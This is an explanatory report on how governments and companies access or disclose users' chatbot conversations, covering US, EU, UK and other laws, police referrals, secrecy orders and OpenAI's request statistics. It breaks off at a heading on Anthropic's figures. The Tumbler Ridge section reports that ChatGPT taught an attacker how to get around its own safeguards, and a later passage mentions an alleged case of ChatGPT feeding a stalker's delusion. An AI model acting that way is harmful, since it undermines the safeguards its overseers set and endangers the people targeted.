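These examples involve browsing records and commercial data, not chat logs. If the Stored Communications Act covers a chatbot company, it generally forbids the company from selling users' conversations to anyone, or their account records to the government. A broker is more likely to get conversations from a browser extension that copies whatever is on the screen, because the extension's maker may not be a provider under the act. In a November 2026 letter, more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to stop agencies from getting around the law by buying data, and to require a warrant before agencies search Section 702 data for information about Americans.

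## Demands from other countries

A detective in Lyon can't ask an American judge for a warrant the way American police can. Suppose the user who asked how long a poison stays detectable lives in Lyon, as did the relative who has since died. The suspect, the victim and the witnesses are all in France, but the conversation was with an American company.

Cases like this are the main argument for cross-border access, because evidence of an ordinary local crime can now be stored abroad. The US Department of Justice made this argument when it asked Congress to let American companies answer British orders directly. If police have no workable way to get that evidence, their government may also force companies to store data on its own territory, where it is easier to seize. But a government that treats criticism as a crime may make the same demands for data about its critics.

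### Requests to a local subsidiary

A provider first has to work out which of its companies should answer a demand. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), in effect since 1 January, this depends on where the user lives. OpenAI Ireland serves residents of Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A US company serves most other users, including those in Britain.

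OpenAI Ireland requires Irish police to bring an order that a judge has authorised. Police from other countries must normally ask their own government to approach the Irish one. OpenAI's US company also sends most foreign police to government channels. Both companies may answer a foreign order directly "in some cases", if the order would bind a company in the requesting country and answering is consistent with the law of OpenAI's home country for that service and with international human rights norms. OpenAI's policy doesn't list these cases.

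US law limits what a US provider may disclose to a foreign government. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) generally forbids providers to disclose content, even in response to an ordinary foreign court order. Its restriction on giving non-content records to a "governmental entity" covers only American entities, so a US provider may choose to give a foreign government a user's name and IP address, though the SCA doesn't require it to.

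An AI company's sales office abroad may have no access to conversations. If police serve an order on the office, its employees can truthfully answer that they have nothing to produce, but the police can still arrest them.

### Mutual legal assistance treaties

Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, governments collect evidence for each other. If the poison suspect lived in São Paulo, Brazilian police would send a request through their government to the US Department of Justice. An American prosecutor would ask a judge for a warrant, which the judge would assess under the American test of probable cause. OpenAI would receive a US warrant and give the chats to American officials, who would pass them to Brazil. A country without a treaty can send letters rogatory, a formal request from one court to another.

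A treaty request gives the user the protection of an American judge, but it is slow. An agency can have a deleted chat preserved for 180 days if it renews its preservation request, and the treaty request may take longer than that.

### CLOUD Act agreements

The CLOUD Act (2018) gave selected countries a faster way to obtain data from US providers. Once a country has signed an agreement with the US government, the Stored Communications Act no longer prevents providers from disclosing content in response to that country's qualifying orders. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. A British order can therefore go directly to OpenAI's US company without review by an American judge.

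Under the act, each order must concern a serious crime, rest on credible facts and be open to review by a court or another independent authority. It may not target Americans or anyone in the United States, and the foreign government may not use it to infringe freedom of speech. The order must also name a specific person, account, device or other identifier. That should rule out searches by topic, such as a demand for every user who asked about a particular poison.

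However, these limits depend heavily on the country that issues the order. The US Attorney General certifies that the country's laws protect civil liberties. No court can review that decision, although Congress has 180 days to block an agreement. Once an agreement takes effect, the provider's lawyers may be the only people on the American side who read an order before the company obeys it.

The CLOUD Act also confirms that a US provider served with an American warrant must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad. Storing the Lyon suspect's chats in Dublin would not protect them from such a warrant if OpenAI's US company could still retrieve them. The act lets a provider ask a court to cancel a demand if complying would break foreign law, but only when the customer is a foreigner living abroad and the foreign country has an agreement with the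 United States under the act. France has none, so OpenAI would have to rely on less certain judge-made rules about respecting other countries' laws.

European governments dislike this. EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026) reports that on 23 November US Secretary of State Marco Rubio instructed diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the act. At the time, France and the EU were considering protections against foreign legal demands.

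### The EU e-Evidence rules

The detective in Lyon may now have a quicker option. The e-Evidence Regulation began to apply in every EU country except Denmark on 18 August 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. The regulation lets authorities in one country send a binding European Production Order directly to a provider established or represented in another.

*The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) sets out the requirements for EU orders to providers. A judge must issue or approve any order for content, and the crime must carry a possible sentence of at least three years or be on a short list, mostly of computer offences. A prosecutor can order basic subscriber details without a judge. The provider has 10 days to respond, or 8 hours in an emergency. Authorities can make it preserve data for 60 days and may extend this by 30 days.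 A company that refuses without an accepted reason risks a penalty of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The provider usually receives a certificate instead of the order itself, and the certificate can omit some of the information behind the order. The provider can object that the certificate is incomplete or plainly mistaken, or that compliance would break another country's law. But it would struggle to notice that an investigation described as a fraud case was really about a journalist's sources.

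Authorities in the provider's chosen EU country enforce the orders and can refuse some, for example when disclosure would manifestly breach fundamental rights. Much of this work falls to Ireland because large technology companies hold vast amounts of data there, according to the Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026). But the regulation doesn't require French authorities to notify Ireland when the crime took place in France and the suspect lives there. In the Lyon case, OpenAI might be the only party outside France to examine the demand.

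It is unclear whether the rules cover chatbots. Digital Policy Alert's *Transposition period concludes for Directive (EU) 2023/1544* notes that the companion directive excludes services whose users communicate only with the provider, and services for which data storage is ancillary. A chatbot user arguably communicates only with the provider, but people keep years of conversations and files in their accounts, so storage looks like a central part of the product. Nobody tells providers in advance that they are covered, so a company may learn what a national authority thinks only when an order arrives.

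Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in implementation in the Netherlands and many other member states on the day the rules took effect. If OpenAI's US company holds the chats, the SCA may still forbid it to release them. An agreement between the EU and the United States could remove that conflict, but it was still under negotiation in June 2026.

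### Laws about keeping logs

Governments cannot use any of these demands to obtain a conversation that the provider has already deleted. Some countries therefore require companies to keep logs for a minimum period, while EU data-protection law limits how long companies may keep them.

| Law | Effect on logs | Access |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems must record events; companies must keep the logs for at least six months | Regulators, on a reasoned request |
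| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Companies must not keep personal data longer than they need it | Creates no police power to demand data |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Companies must keep network logs for at least six months | Companies must assist police and state security agencies |
| India's 2022 cyber-security directions | Companies must keep system logs for 180 days | The government's cyber-security agency, CERT-In, can order companies to provide them |

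The AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An EU amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, but an employer who uses one to rank job applicants may bring it under the rules. Even then, the act requires a record of events that helps trace how the system worked, and this record need not be a full transcript.

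The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so a provider has to justify the one it chooses. It would need a good reason to keep safety scores for seven years. Users can also ask a company to erase their data. The company can refuse if it has a legal obligation to keep the data, but only under EU or member-state law, so this exception did not cover the 2025 New York order requiring OpenAI to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations. A separate exception for legal claims may have covered some of that data.

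China combines retention with broad state access. Its 2023 rules on generative AI forbid providers from unlawfully keeping prompts that identify users, but also require them to keep records of users' illegal activity and report it to the authorities. In practice, access also depends on where a company stores its data. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) notes that a local company runs Apple's iCloud service in mainland China and stores users' photos and documents there. The same concern about state access applies to conversations with a chatbot hosted in China, but not to those with a Chinese model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer, because those conversations never reach the company. Canada has considered proposals for a duty to report some users to the police.

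India's directions cover the logs of all of a company's computer systems. Those logs might record when an account connected but nothing the user typed.

### UK notices and Apple's encrypted backups

Britain can also require a company to remain able to read its users' data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to build or maintain the means to help with investigations. A notice doesn't authorise access to anyone's account, according to CADE's *Apple challenges UK order on access to encrypted iCloud data*. Investigators need separate authority for that. Companies must not reveal that they have received a notice, even to the US Congress, according to FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025).

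In January 2025, the British government gave Apple a notice concerning backups and other data in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple offered an optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, that kept the encryption keys for most of this data on users' own devices, so the company could not read it even with a warrant. After The Washington Post revealed the notice in February, Apple withdrew the feature for new users in Britain and told existing users there that they would eventually have to turn it off.

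The notice reportedly covered Apple users worldwide. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* observed that seeking Americans' data appeared to contradict the data-sharing rules between Britain and the United States. Those rules forbid Britain from targeting Americans, but a notice only creates the capability to access data. The British government reportedly withdrew the first notice and issued another, which press reports suggest applies only to Britain.

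Apple challenged the government again in 2026, alongside a case brought by Privacy International and other campaigners. For almost two years the government refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected that position and confirmed that Apple had received one. According to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), the judges found that adversaries would learn nothing from confirmation that they could not find elsewhere. The judges did not publish the notice or decide whether it was lawful. The parties expect a hearing on its lawfulness in the first half of 2027. Apple questions whether the act lets the government regulate the security features a company offers at all.

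The government replies that Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". This is a fair point when a judge would let police read a suspect's data. But Apple can maintain that ability only by holding keys for many people who aren't suspects, and thieves or other governments could then try to obtain those keys.

Chatbot companies can already read their users' conversations, so a notice would matter less for them unless they tried to give up that access, for instance by encrypting saved chats with keys that only users held. If the act covers chatbots, the government could try to block the change for British users, and the company could not tell them why.

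### An order for a dissident's chats

Suppose Samira, a journalist, uses an American chatbot to draft articles about her president's finances. Her country has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. A court there uses a law against insulting the head of state to order the provider's local office to hand over her conversations within ten days. They are stored on servers in the United States.

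The US Stored Communications Act forbids the provider from handing over Samira's conversation logs, and she could sue if it did. But her own country's law penalises refusal, and a court there might fine the company, block the chatbot or order the arrest of its local manager.

The provider can reply that US law prohibits disclosure and direct the court to the treaty process or letters rogatory. Either request would probably fail, because an American judge would be unlikely to approve a search over speech that the US Constitution protects. The provider should also refuse to give Samira's name and IP address. The SCA would let it disclose them, but they might be all the police need to find her.

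If a court held that the SCA did not cover chatbots, the company could still refuse, but it could no longer say that American law required it to. A CLOUD Act agreement would also remove the statutory ban for qualifying orders, although an order to punish political speech should not qualify. If Samira had fled to the United States, her government could not target her under an agreement.

None of this helps the local manager if the police arrest him. A company that expects such orders can move its staff out of the country beforehand, but it may then lose its business there, and Samira may lose access to the chatbot.

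## When a company reports a conversation to the police unasked

In a proactive referral, a provider reports a user's conversation to the authorities without a government request. The suspicion starts with the company, whereas investigators who send a warrant or a foreign production order already suspect something. The company chooses which users' conversations to report, and the police receive them before any judge has weighed the evidence.

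### What US law lets a company disclose

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) generally forbids providers to disclose content, so a company that wants to report a user needs one of the exceptions in 18 U.S.C. 2702. (This assumes that the act covers chatbots. If it doesn't, the company has a freer hand.)

The main exception, as of 2026, is for emergencies. A provider may give content to a government body, but does not have to, if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The content must relate to the emergency. Asking how long a poison stays detectable does not create an emergency, but there probably is one if the user adds that he has bought the poison and will be serving dinner to a relative on Friday.

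The other exceptions are less useful against violence. A provider may disclose content with the user's consent, which it might claim to have through its terms of service. It may disclose what it needs to protect its own rights or property, for instance when a user attacks its systems. It may also tell police about content that it obtained inadvertently and that appears to relate to a crime, but a company that deliberately scans every conversation would struggle to argue that it found something inadvertently.

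Some companies reserve the right to disclose more than the emergency exception allows. Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows disclosure to police to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property" (quoted in Constantin, *'You are never truly anonymous'*, 2026). The emergency exception wouldn't cover a user's threat to burn down an empty warehouse, so Anthropic would need a different exception to report it, probably consent. Anthropic also says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate" about operations that include fraud and influence campaigns. That intelligence could include users' conversations or be limited to descriptions of the attackers' methods.

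The emergency exception covers only American government bodies, so on a literal reading OpenAI's US company could not use it to send a Canadian's chats to the Canadian police. The company could still give the police account details, or it could alert the FBI and let the FBI contact them.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

US law (18 U.S.C. 2258A) requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearinghouse that passes reports to police. The duty applies even when no danger is imminent. Since 2024, providers have also had to report child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, and to preserve what they report for a year. OpenAI and Anthropic look for child sexual abuse material, although the statute does not require them to.

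OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, 69% more than the 75,027 it sent in the same months of 2025. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports for the first half of 2026. These included hash matches, 2,018 reports from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images, and 193 about grooming, enticement, trafficking or immediate risk to a child.

These figures are numbers of reports, not offenders. OpenAI may file several reports on one user or one image, and its total includes follow-up reports. That total may be higher than Anthropic's simply because OpenAI has more users or because more people upload pictures to it.

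Hash-matching works well for child sexual abuse images because possessing one is itself illegal and someone has already checked an identical copy. It can't identify a threat to kill, because the same sentence could be a plan, a joke or a line of dialogue, and the company has to guess which.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user for conversations about gun violence and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 (the date given in Wikipedia's *Deaths linked to chatbots*), that user, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

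OpenAI explained that it had found no credible and imminent plan. As Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, the account had already passed through automated detection and human review, so the outcome depended on where the company had set its threshold for going to the police, not on a failure of detection.

On 26 February, OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, that it had already made its criteria for police referrals more flexible. It could now refer a user who had not explicitly stated a target, a means or a time. The company repeated this in its public safety notice in April but still required an "imminent and credible" risk. It is hard to see how reviewers can apply both standards, since a threat with no stated time is difficult to call imminent.

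The old threshold for referrals left a bad gap. A ban stops someone from using one account but doesn't affect their access to a gun. Police can check a name against firearms licences or earlier calls to a house, which a chatbot company can't do. It is unknown whether a referral would have prevented the killings, because officers would have needed grounds to act on words written eight months before the attack.

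In September, after an American journalist published some of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, the Canadian government said they raised "serious questions" about OpenAI. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that the chatbot had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards. British Columbia's privacy commissioner then ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation, and OpenAI asked the provincial supreme court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

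If a company flags a user and does nothing further, plaintiffs can use the record of that flag to show what the company knew. Its lawyers may conclude that it should refer more people to the police, or that it should monitor conversations less closely, which would be worse for nearly everyone.

### A diary entry in Florida

Fifteen months after OpenAI's decision, Anthropic made the opposite decision about a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida. She allegedly told Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026 that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. She wrote at 1:07 the next morning that she had a new gun. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) takes these details from a local outlet's account of the arrest report. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, reviewers judged them serious, and the company contacted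 law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident.

Prosecutors charged her on 30 September under Florida Statute 836.10, which covers written threats to kill or carry out a mass shooting. The offence is a second-degree felony with a maximum sentence of 15 years. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November 2026, the last step the press has reported.

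The company had a strong case for telling the police, because she had named a target, claimed to have a weapon and suggested that she would act soon. The case for punishing her for the messages alone is weaker. She told officers that she uses AI like a "diary", and the statute requires that she made the threat in a way that allowed another person to view it, as TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) notes, so a threat in a private notebook would not qualify.

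A prosecutor could answer that Anthropic's reviewers can view chats. On that argument, misuse monitoring would supply both an element of the crime and the evidence for it. The defence could rely on *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). The Supreme Court held in that case that prosecutors must show the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat. This is hard to show if the speaker thought nobody was reading the chat.

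A Florida woman's conversation with Claude was at least the third of its kind to reach police since August, according to the headline of Downing (2026), *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. In August, OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI after he described a detailed plan to murder his ex-girlfriend, and police arrested him. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), concludes that the report plausibly prevented harm. A detailed plan to kill a particular woman is about as strong a reason for a referral as a company is likely to have.

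### What six companies tell users about referrals

Cheon and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether users could learn from public documents when a company would report them. They read 27 documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

They judged these against eight criteria they drew from the rules that let therapists and communications providers break confidentiality. They treated some criteria as required and others as presumptive, meaning that a company could depart from them only under narrow exceptions it had published. The rest were recommended.

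| Criterion | Strength | What the documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or body | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires one |
| Judgement from facts, by a human, on published factors | Required | Only OpenAI says that people decide; no company publishes the deciding facts |
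| Police only for risks to others, not self-harm | Recommended | Only OpenAI, as of August 2025 |
| Minimum information | Required | Only Microsoft says that it limits the amount |
| Separate control over later use in punishment | Recommended, for the state | Not a test for companies |
| Notice of the rules beforehand, and of the referral afterwards | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI describes both its criteria and its procedure; no company promises later notice |

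OpenAI rates well only if its safety notice takes precedence over its privacy policy. The safety notice limits referrals to risks to life, but the later privacy policy still allows sharing with governments to protect rights and property. The researchers gave priority to the safety notice, which deals specifically with referrals. If the privacy policy governs, no company limits referrals to risks to life. OpenAI could settle this by stating which document prevails.

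Three evaluators, all co-authors of the study, judged each company on each point and agreed unanimously on 41 of 48 judgements. This shows that they applied their guidelines consistently, but not that the criteria are right. For example, the study counts human review and published deciding factors as "required" because the researchers think they should be, although none of the three legal rules they used as benchmarks demands either.

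The study also covers policies, not practice, which can be more or less careful than the policies. Anthropic's documents do not say that a person reviews a conversation before a referral, but according to investigators, a team of people did so in Florida. A company could also publish careful rules and not follow them.

Companies may resist publishing their reporting thresholds because a dangerous user could stay just below them. Cheon and colleagues ask companies to publish only the factors that count, such as a target, a weapon or a date, and would let them keep their detection methods secret. That seems a fair compromise. A user who learns that naming a victim matters might leave out the name, but people who confide in a chatbot in a rage have probably not read the company's policies.

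Notifying a user after a report is harder, since it could tip off someone who is still dangerous. The researchers propose that companies wait until the danger has passed. Canada's federal privacy statute, as it stood in 2025, however, required an organisation that disclosed someone's information because of an emergency threatening life, health or security to tell that person in writing without delay. The statute also allowed disclosures to the police on other grounds that didn't require this notice.

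### A worked example: 1,000 attackers among a billion users

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else.

It flags 900 people who are planning violence and about 100,000 who are not. Because planned violence is so rare, only about one in 112 flags is right.

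Reviewers then have to find the 900 real planners among the flags. At 20 minutes per flag, this would take about 33,600 hours, or a year's work for 17 people, which is manageable. Accuracy is harder to achieve. Suppose reviewers correctly refer 90% of the real planners, or 810 people.

| Innocent flagged users whom reviewers wrongly refer | Innocent people reported | Planners reported | Share of reports that are right |
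|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 810 | 14% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 810 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 810 | 89% |

For even half of the reports to be right, reviewers must clear more than 99 of every 100 innocent people whose conversations they read. They must judge from text alone, and they will rarely learn whether someone they cleared was dangerous. The software or the reviewers will also miss 190 of the 1,000 planners.

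Lowering the threshold, as OpenAI did, worsens this trade-off. Suppose a looser detector catches 95% of planners but wrongly flags 0.05% of other users. It finds 50 more planners and adds about 400,000 false flags, or 8,000 for each extra planner. Some people would accept 8,000 false flags to prevent a school shooting, and they may be right if a reviewer only reads those users' chats. The trade-off looks much worse if the police visit them. A 2019 article by Mason Marks, cited by Cheon and colleagues, warns that automated detection of suicide risk can lead to confrontations with police and unnecessary hospitalisation.

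### When the police need a warrant to read a referral

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies acting on their own. If a company searches its users' data and gives the police the result, officers without a warrant may examine only what the company has already examined. The Supreme Court applied this private-search doctrine in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), where employees of a freight company opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. Federal agents could reopen the parcel because they would learn almost nothing beyond what the employees had already told them.

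What counts as examining a file is less clear when software does it. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's hash-matching identified one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened the message and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit appeals court, in an opinion by future Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was a government entity and that its analyst had gone beyond AOL's search.

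In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an officer without a warrant opened four images that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had opened. The Ninth Circuit held that he had exceeded Google's search because he learned what the images showed, while Google had only reported their classification. The Second Circuit reached the same conclusion in *Maher*, but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree, and treat a hash match as reliable enough that an officer who opens the file is only confirming the match.

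Suppose a reviewer reads 40 messages and sends them to the police. Officers can probably read those 40 without a warrant. If the company attaches three years of the user's other conversations, officers should get a warrant before reading those. If a classifier sends a report automatically and nobody at the company has read the chat, *Wilson* and *Maher* suggest that the police need a warrant to open it. The argument for requiring one is stronger than it was for images, because a hash match identifies a known file, while a classifier only estimates what a conversation means.

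Human review therefore lets the police read the reported conversation without a warrant. It still seems worth having because it protects innocent users from mistaken reports, and many of the detector's flags in the worked example were wrong.

### Would a legal duty change the answer?

A company that searches on the government's behalf may become its agent. The Fourth Amendment then applies to the company's search, and the private-search doctrine no longer exempts it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules let railways test their crews for drugs and alcohol after certain incidents, but did not require these tests. The Supreme Court still treated them as government searches, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results.

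Courts have generally treated companies' scans for child abuse images as private searches, partly because Section 2258A requires providers to report what they find but not to look for it. If Congress ordered AI companies to scan for violent plans, that argument would no longer apply. Each scan could then count as a warrantless government search of someone not suspected of a crime, and judges might exclude the resulting evidence, which could make dangerous people harder to convict.

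A duty to report only what a company already knows is easier to defend in court than a duty to scan conversations. But if victims can also sue the company for failing to notice a threat, it may have to scan in practice, and a defendant would then have a better argument that the government forced the company to do so.

Earlier American bills show what a reporting duty might look like. In 2015, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed requiring technology companies to report terrorist activity they knew about. The See Something, Say Something Online Act, introduced in 2020, would have made online services report suspicious messages, including private ones, about major crimes or lose legal protection for what their users post. Neither became law. In Canada, providers have had a duty to report child sexual abuse material since 2011. The Tumbler Ridge killings led British Columbia's premier, David Eby,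 to call for a national threshold for reporting threats.

A national threshold would at least let elected lawmakers, rather than a company's safety team, decide how much danger justifies a call to the police. It would also give users a rule they could read. The risk is over-reporting. If the law punishes companies for missing an attacker but not for mistakenly reporting someone in good faith, they will report anything doubtful, and the police will do the sorting that reviewers should have done. Something like this has happened with child-safety reports, where a 2024 study by Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues, cited by Cheon and colleagues, documented poor-quality reports and overloaded police.

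Any such law would need to limit what companies send and how the state uses it. João Pedro de Mello Barreto's 2025 proposal, summarised by Cheon and colleagues, would pair a reporting duty with data minimisation, purpose limits, legal process and independent oversight. Cheon and colleagues would also require a judge's approval before prosecutors could punish someone for the referred conversation itself. Under that rule, police in Florida could still have gone to the woman's house and checked whether she had a gun, but prosecutors could not have charged her for her words until a judge had asked whether she had done anything beyond typing.

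### The comparison with a therapist

Supporters of a duty often compare chatbots to therapists. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

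In a 2026 article, Anat Lior proposes a narrow version of this duty for AI companies, which courts would apply case by case. It might fit a current California lawsuit. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that staff reviewed it the next day. The account included a chat titled "Violence list expansion" and logs naming people he was targeting. She says the company failed to warn any of them. If that is true, OpenAI knew of a danger to particular people, which is much closer to *Tarasoff* than a vague threat flagged by a classifier.

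The comparison with therapists gives weaker support for a general duty to monitor. A therapist has training, knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding. She also isn't screening a billion people, so she has far fewer false alarms to handle. And a duty to warn may do harm even in therapy. Griffin Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared US states and estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists stopped treating dangerous patients. This is a single study, and chatbot users may behave differently, but it is a reason to doubt that more reporting always reduces violence.

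*Tarasoff* is also an odd precedent for a duty to call the police, since the psychologist did call them and Tarasoff still died. California law now generally lets a therapist meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the police and the victim. An AI company that knows only the victim's first name may be unable to reach them, and the SCA's emergency exception allows it to give content to a government body, but not to the person in danger. If lawmakers want companies to warn victims directly, they will probably have to change that exception too.

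## Notice to users and public counts of government demands

Under the Stored Communications Act, as it stood in 2025, police did not have to tell a user when they got the user's chats with a warrant or asked only for account details. A user who is never charged with a crime will usually find out only if the company tells them. The public also relies on the companies to learn about these demands, because courts often seal warrants and the companies' own reports have the best running totals.

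### What companies promise

OpenAI's 2026 policy promises to notify users before giving their information to a government, unless the law forbids notice. The company may also withhold notice in "exceptional circumstances", such as when it could endanger someone or would reach a thief who has taken over the account. If a legal ban on notice expires, OpenAI tells the user then. Anthropic makes a similar promise, with exceptions for legal bans, emergencies and cases where a child is at risk.

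Advance notice is much more useful than late notice because it lets the user object. Richard Kim could ask a judge to block the demand for his ChatGPT records only because he knew about it before OpenAI answered. A company can challenge a demand itself, but it can't easily tell which of a user's chats were notes for a lawyer. Neither policy sets a minimum time between notice and disclosure, so a company could email the user one evening and hand over the chats the next morning. A required wait of at least a week would make the promise of notice more useful.

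### Non-disclosure orders

The most important exception is the non-disclosure order, which forbids a provider from telling a user about a demand. Under 18 U.S.C. 2705(b), as it stood in 2025, a court must issue one if it finds reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead to destruction of evidence or intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardise an investigation or unduly delay a trial.

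The ground about jeopardising an investigation is broad enough to fit most cases. The ground about destroying evidence is weaker for chat logs than it looks, since a user can't erase the company's copy once the company has preserved it. But the user could still wipe their phone or warn an accomplice.

The statute sets no maximum length for a secrecy order. Microsoft sued over this in 2016, saying it had received 2,576 secrecy orders in 18 months, 1,752 of them with no end date. It dropped the suit after the Justice Department told federal prosecutors in 2017 to request a year or less in most cases. That internal policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and a court can extend an order. If police serve a warrant with a one-year secrecy order on 1 March, the company might produce the chats by mid-March, and the user would learn of it the following March at the earliest.

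A provider can ask the court that issued a nondisclosure order to cancel or shorten it. It can argue that the government has not shown that disclosure poses a real risk, or that the order violates the company's own right to free speech. It can also propose telling only a limited group, such as the lawyers of a business whose employee is under investigation.

In 2023, a special counsel obtained a warrant for Donald Trump's Twitter account, along with an order that barred the company from telling him for 180 days. Twitter challenged the order and withheld the data in the meantime. The trial judge refused to pause the warrant and imposed a fine that started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily, reaching $350,000 by the time Twitter complied. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld both the order and the fine. A provider that challenges such an order may therefore have to hand over a user's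 chats before a court decides whether it can warn the user, when the user can no longer object in advance.

### National Security Letters

The FBI can make a National Security Letter secret without first going to a judge if a senior official certifies that disclosure could harm national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. The company may still tell its lawyers and the staff it needs to answer the letter.

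As of 2025, a company can object without filing a lawsuit by notifying the government that it wants a court to review the secrecy requirement. The government then has 30 days to ask a judge to uphold it. The Ninth Circuit appeals court approved this system in 2017, in a case brought by the internet company Cloudflare and the phone company CREDO Mobile. The FBI must also reconsider the secrecy requirement when it closes the investigation, or three years after a full investigation began. Few companies seem likely to challenge a single letter, since it covers only limited account records and the customer will never know whether they tried.

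### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI publishes its counts every six months. Four of the half-years since January 2024 show how quickly they have grown.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the first half of 2024, OpenAI gave governments the contents of 11 accounts. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed content in response to 62 of 75 requests, covering 84 accounts, and account details in response to 146 of 224, covering 307 accounts. It disclosed data in response to one of ten emergency requests. OpenAI doesn't explain why it disclosed nothing in the other cases. It may have refused, found no matching account, or heard nothing more after asking the police to correct a mistake. These explanations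 have very different implications for how carefully it checks requests.

ChatGPT's growth probably explains much of the early rise. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced in August 2025 that the app had four times as many weekly users as a year before. OpenAI received 57 non-content requests and 13 content requests in the second half of 2024. In the same months of 2025, it received 3.9 times as many non-content requests and 5.8 times as many content requests. Requests for account details therefore grew about as fast as the number of users, while requests for conversations grew faster, though a few extra warrants can change that multiple considerably when the starting count is only 13.

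Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, non-content requests nearly tripled and content requests nearly doubled. User growth doesn't explain these increases. Turley had put weekly users at about 700 million in August 2025, and Cox reported more than 900 million users in September 2026. If both figures measure the same thing, ChatGPT grew by roughly 30% in a year. Most likely, more investigators have learned that they can request this data. OpenAI's referrals may also have added to the total, since police who receive part of a conversation have a reason to seek a warrant for the rest. The company loosened its referral criteria early in 2026.

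The numbers are still far smaller than those of a large social media company. OpenAI received 794 requests of all three kinds in the first half of 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, received 374,516 in the first half of 2025, according to a chart of the company's figures on the data site Voronoi.

### Anthropic's figures

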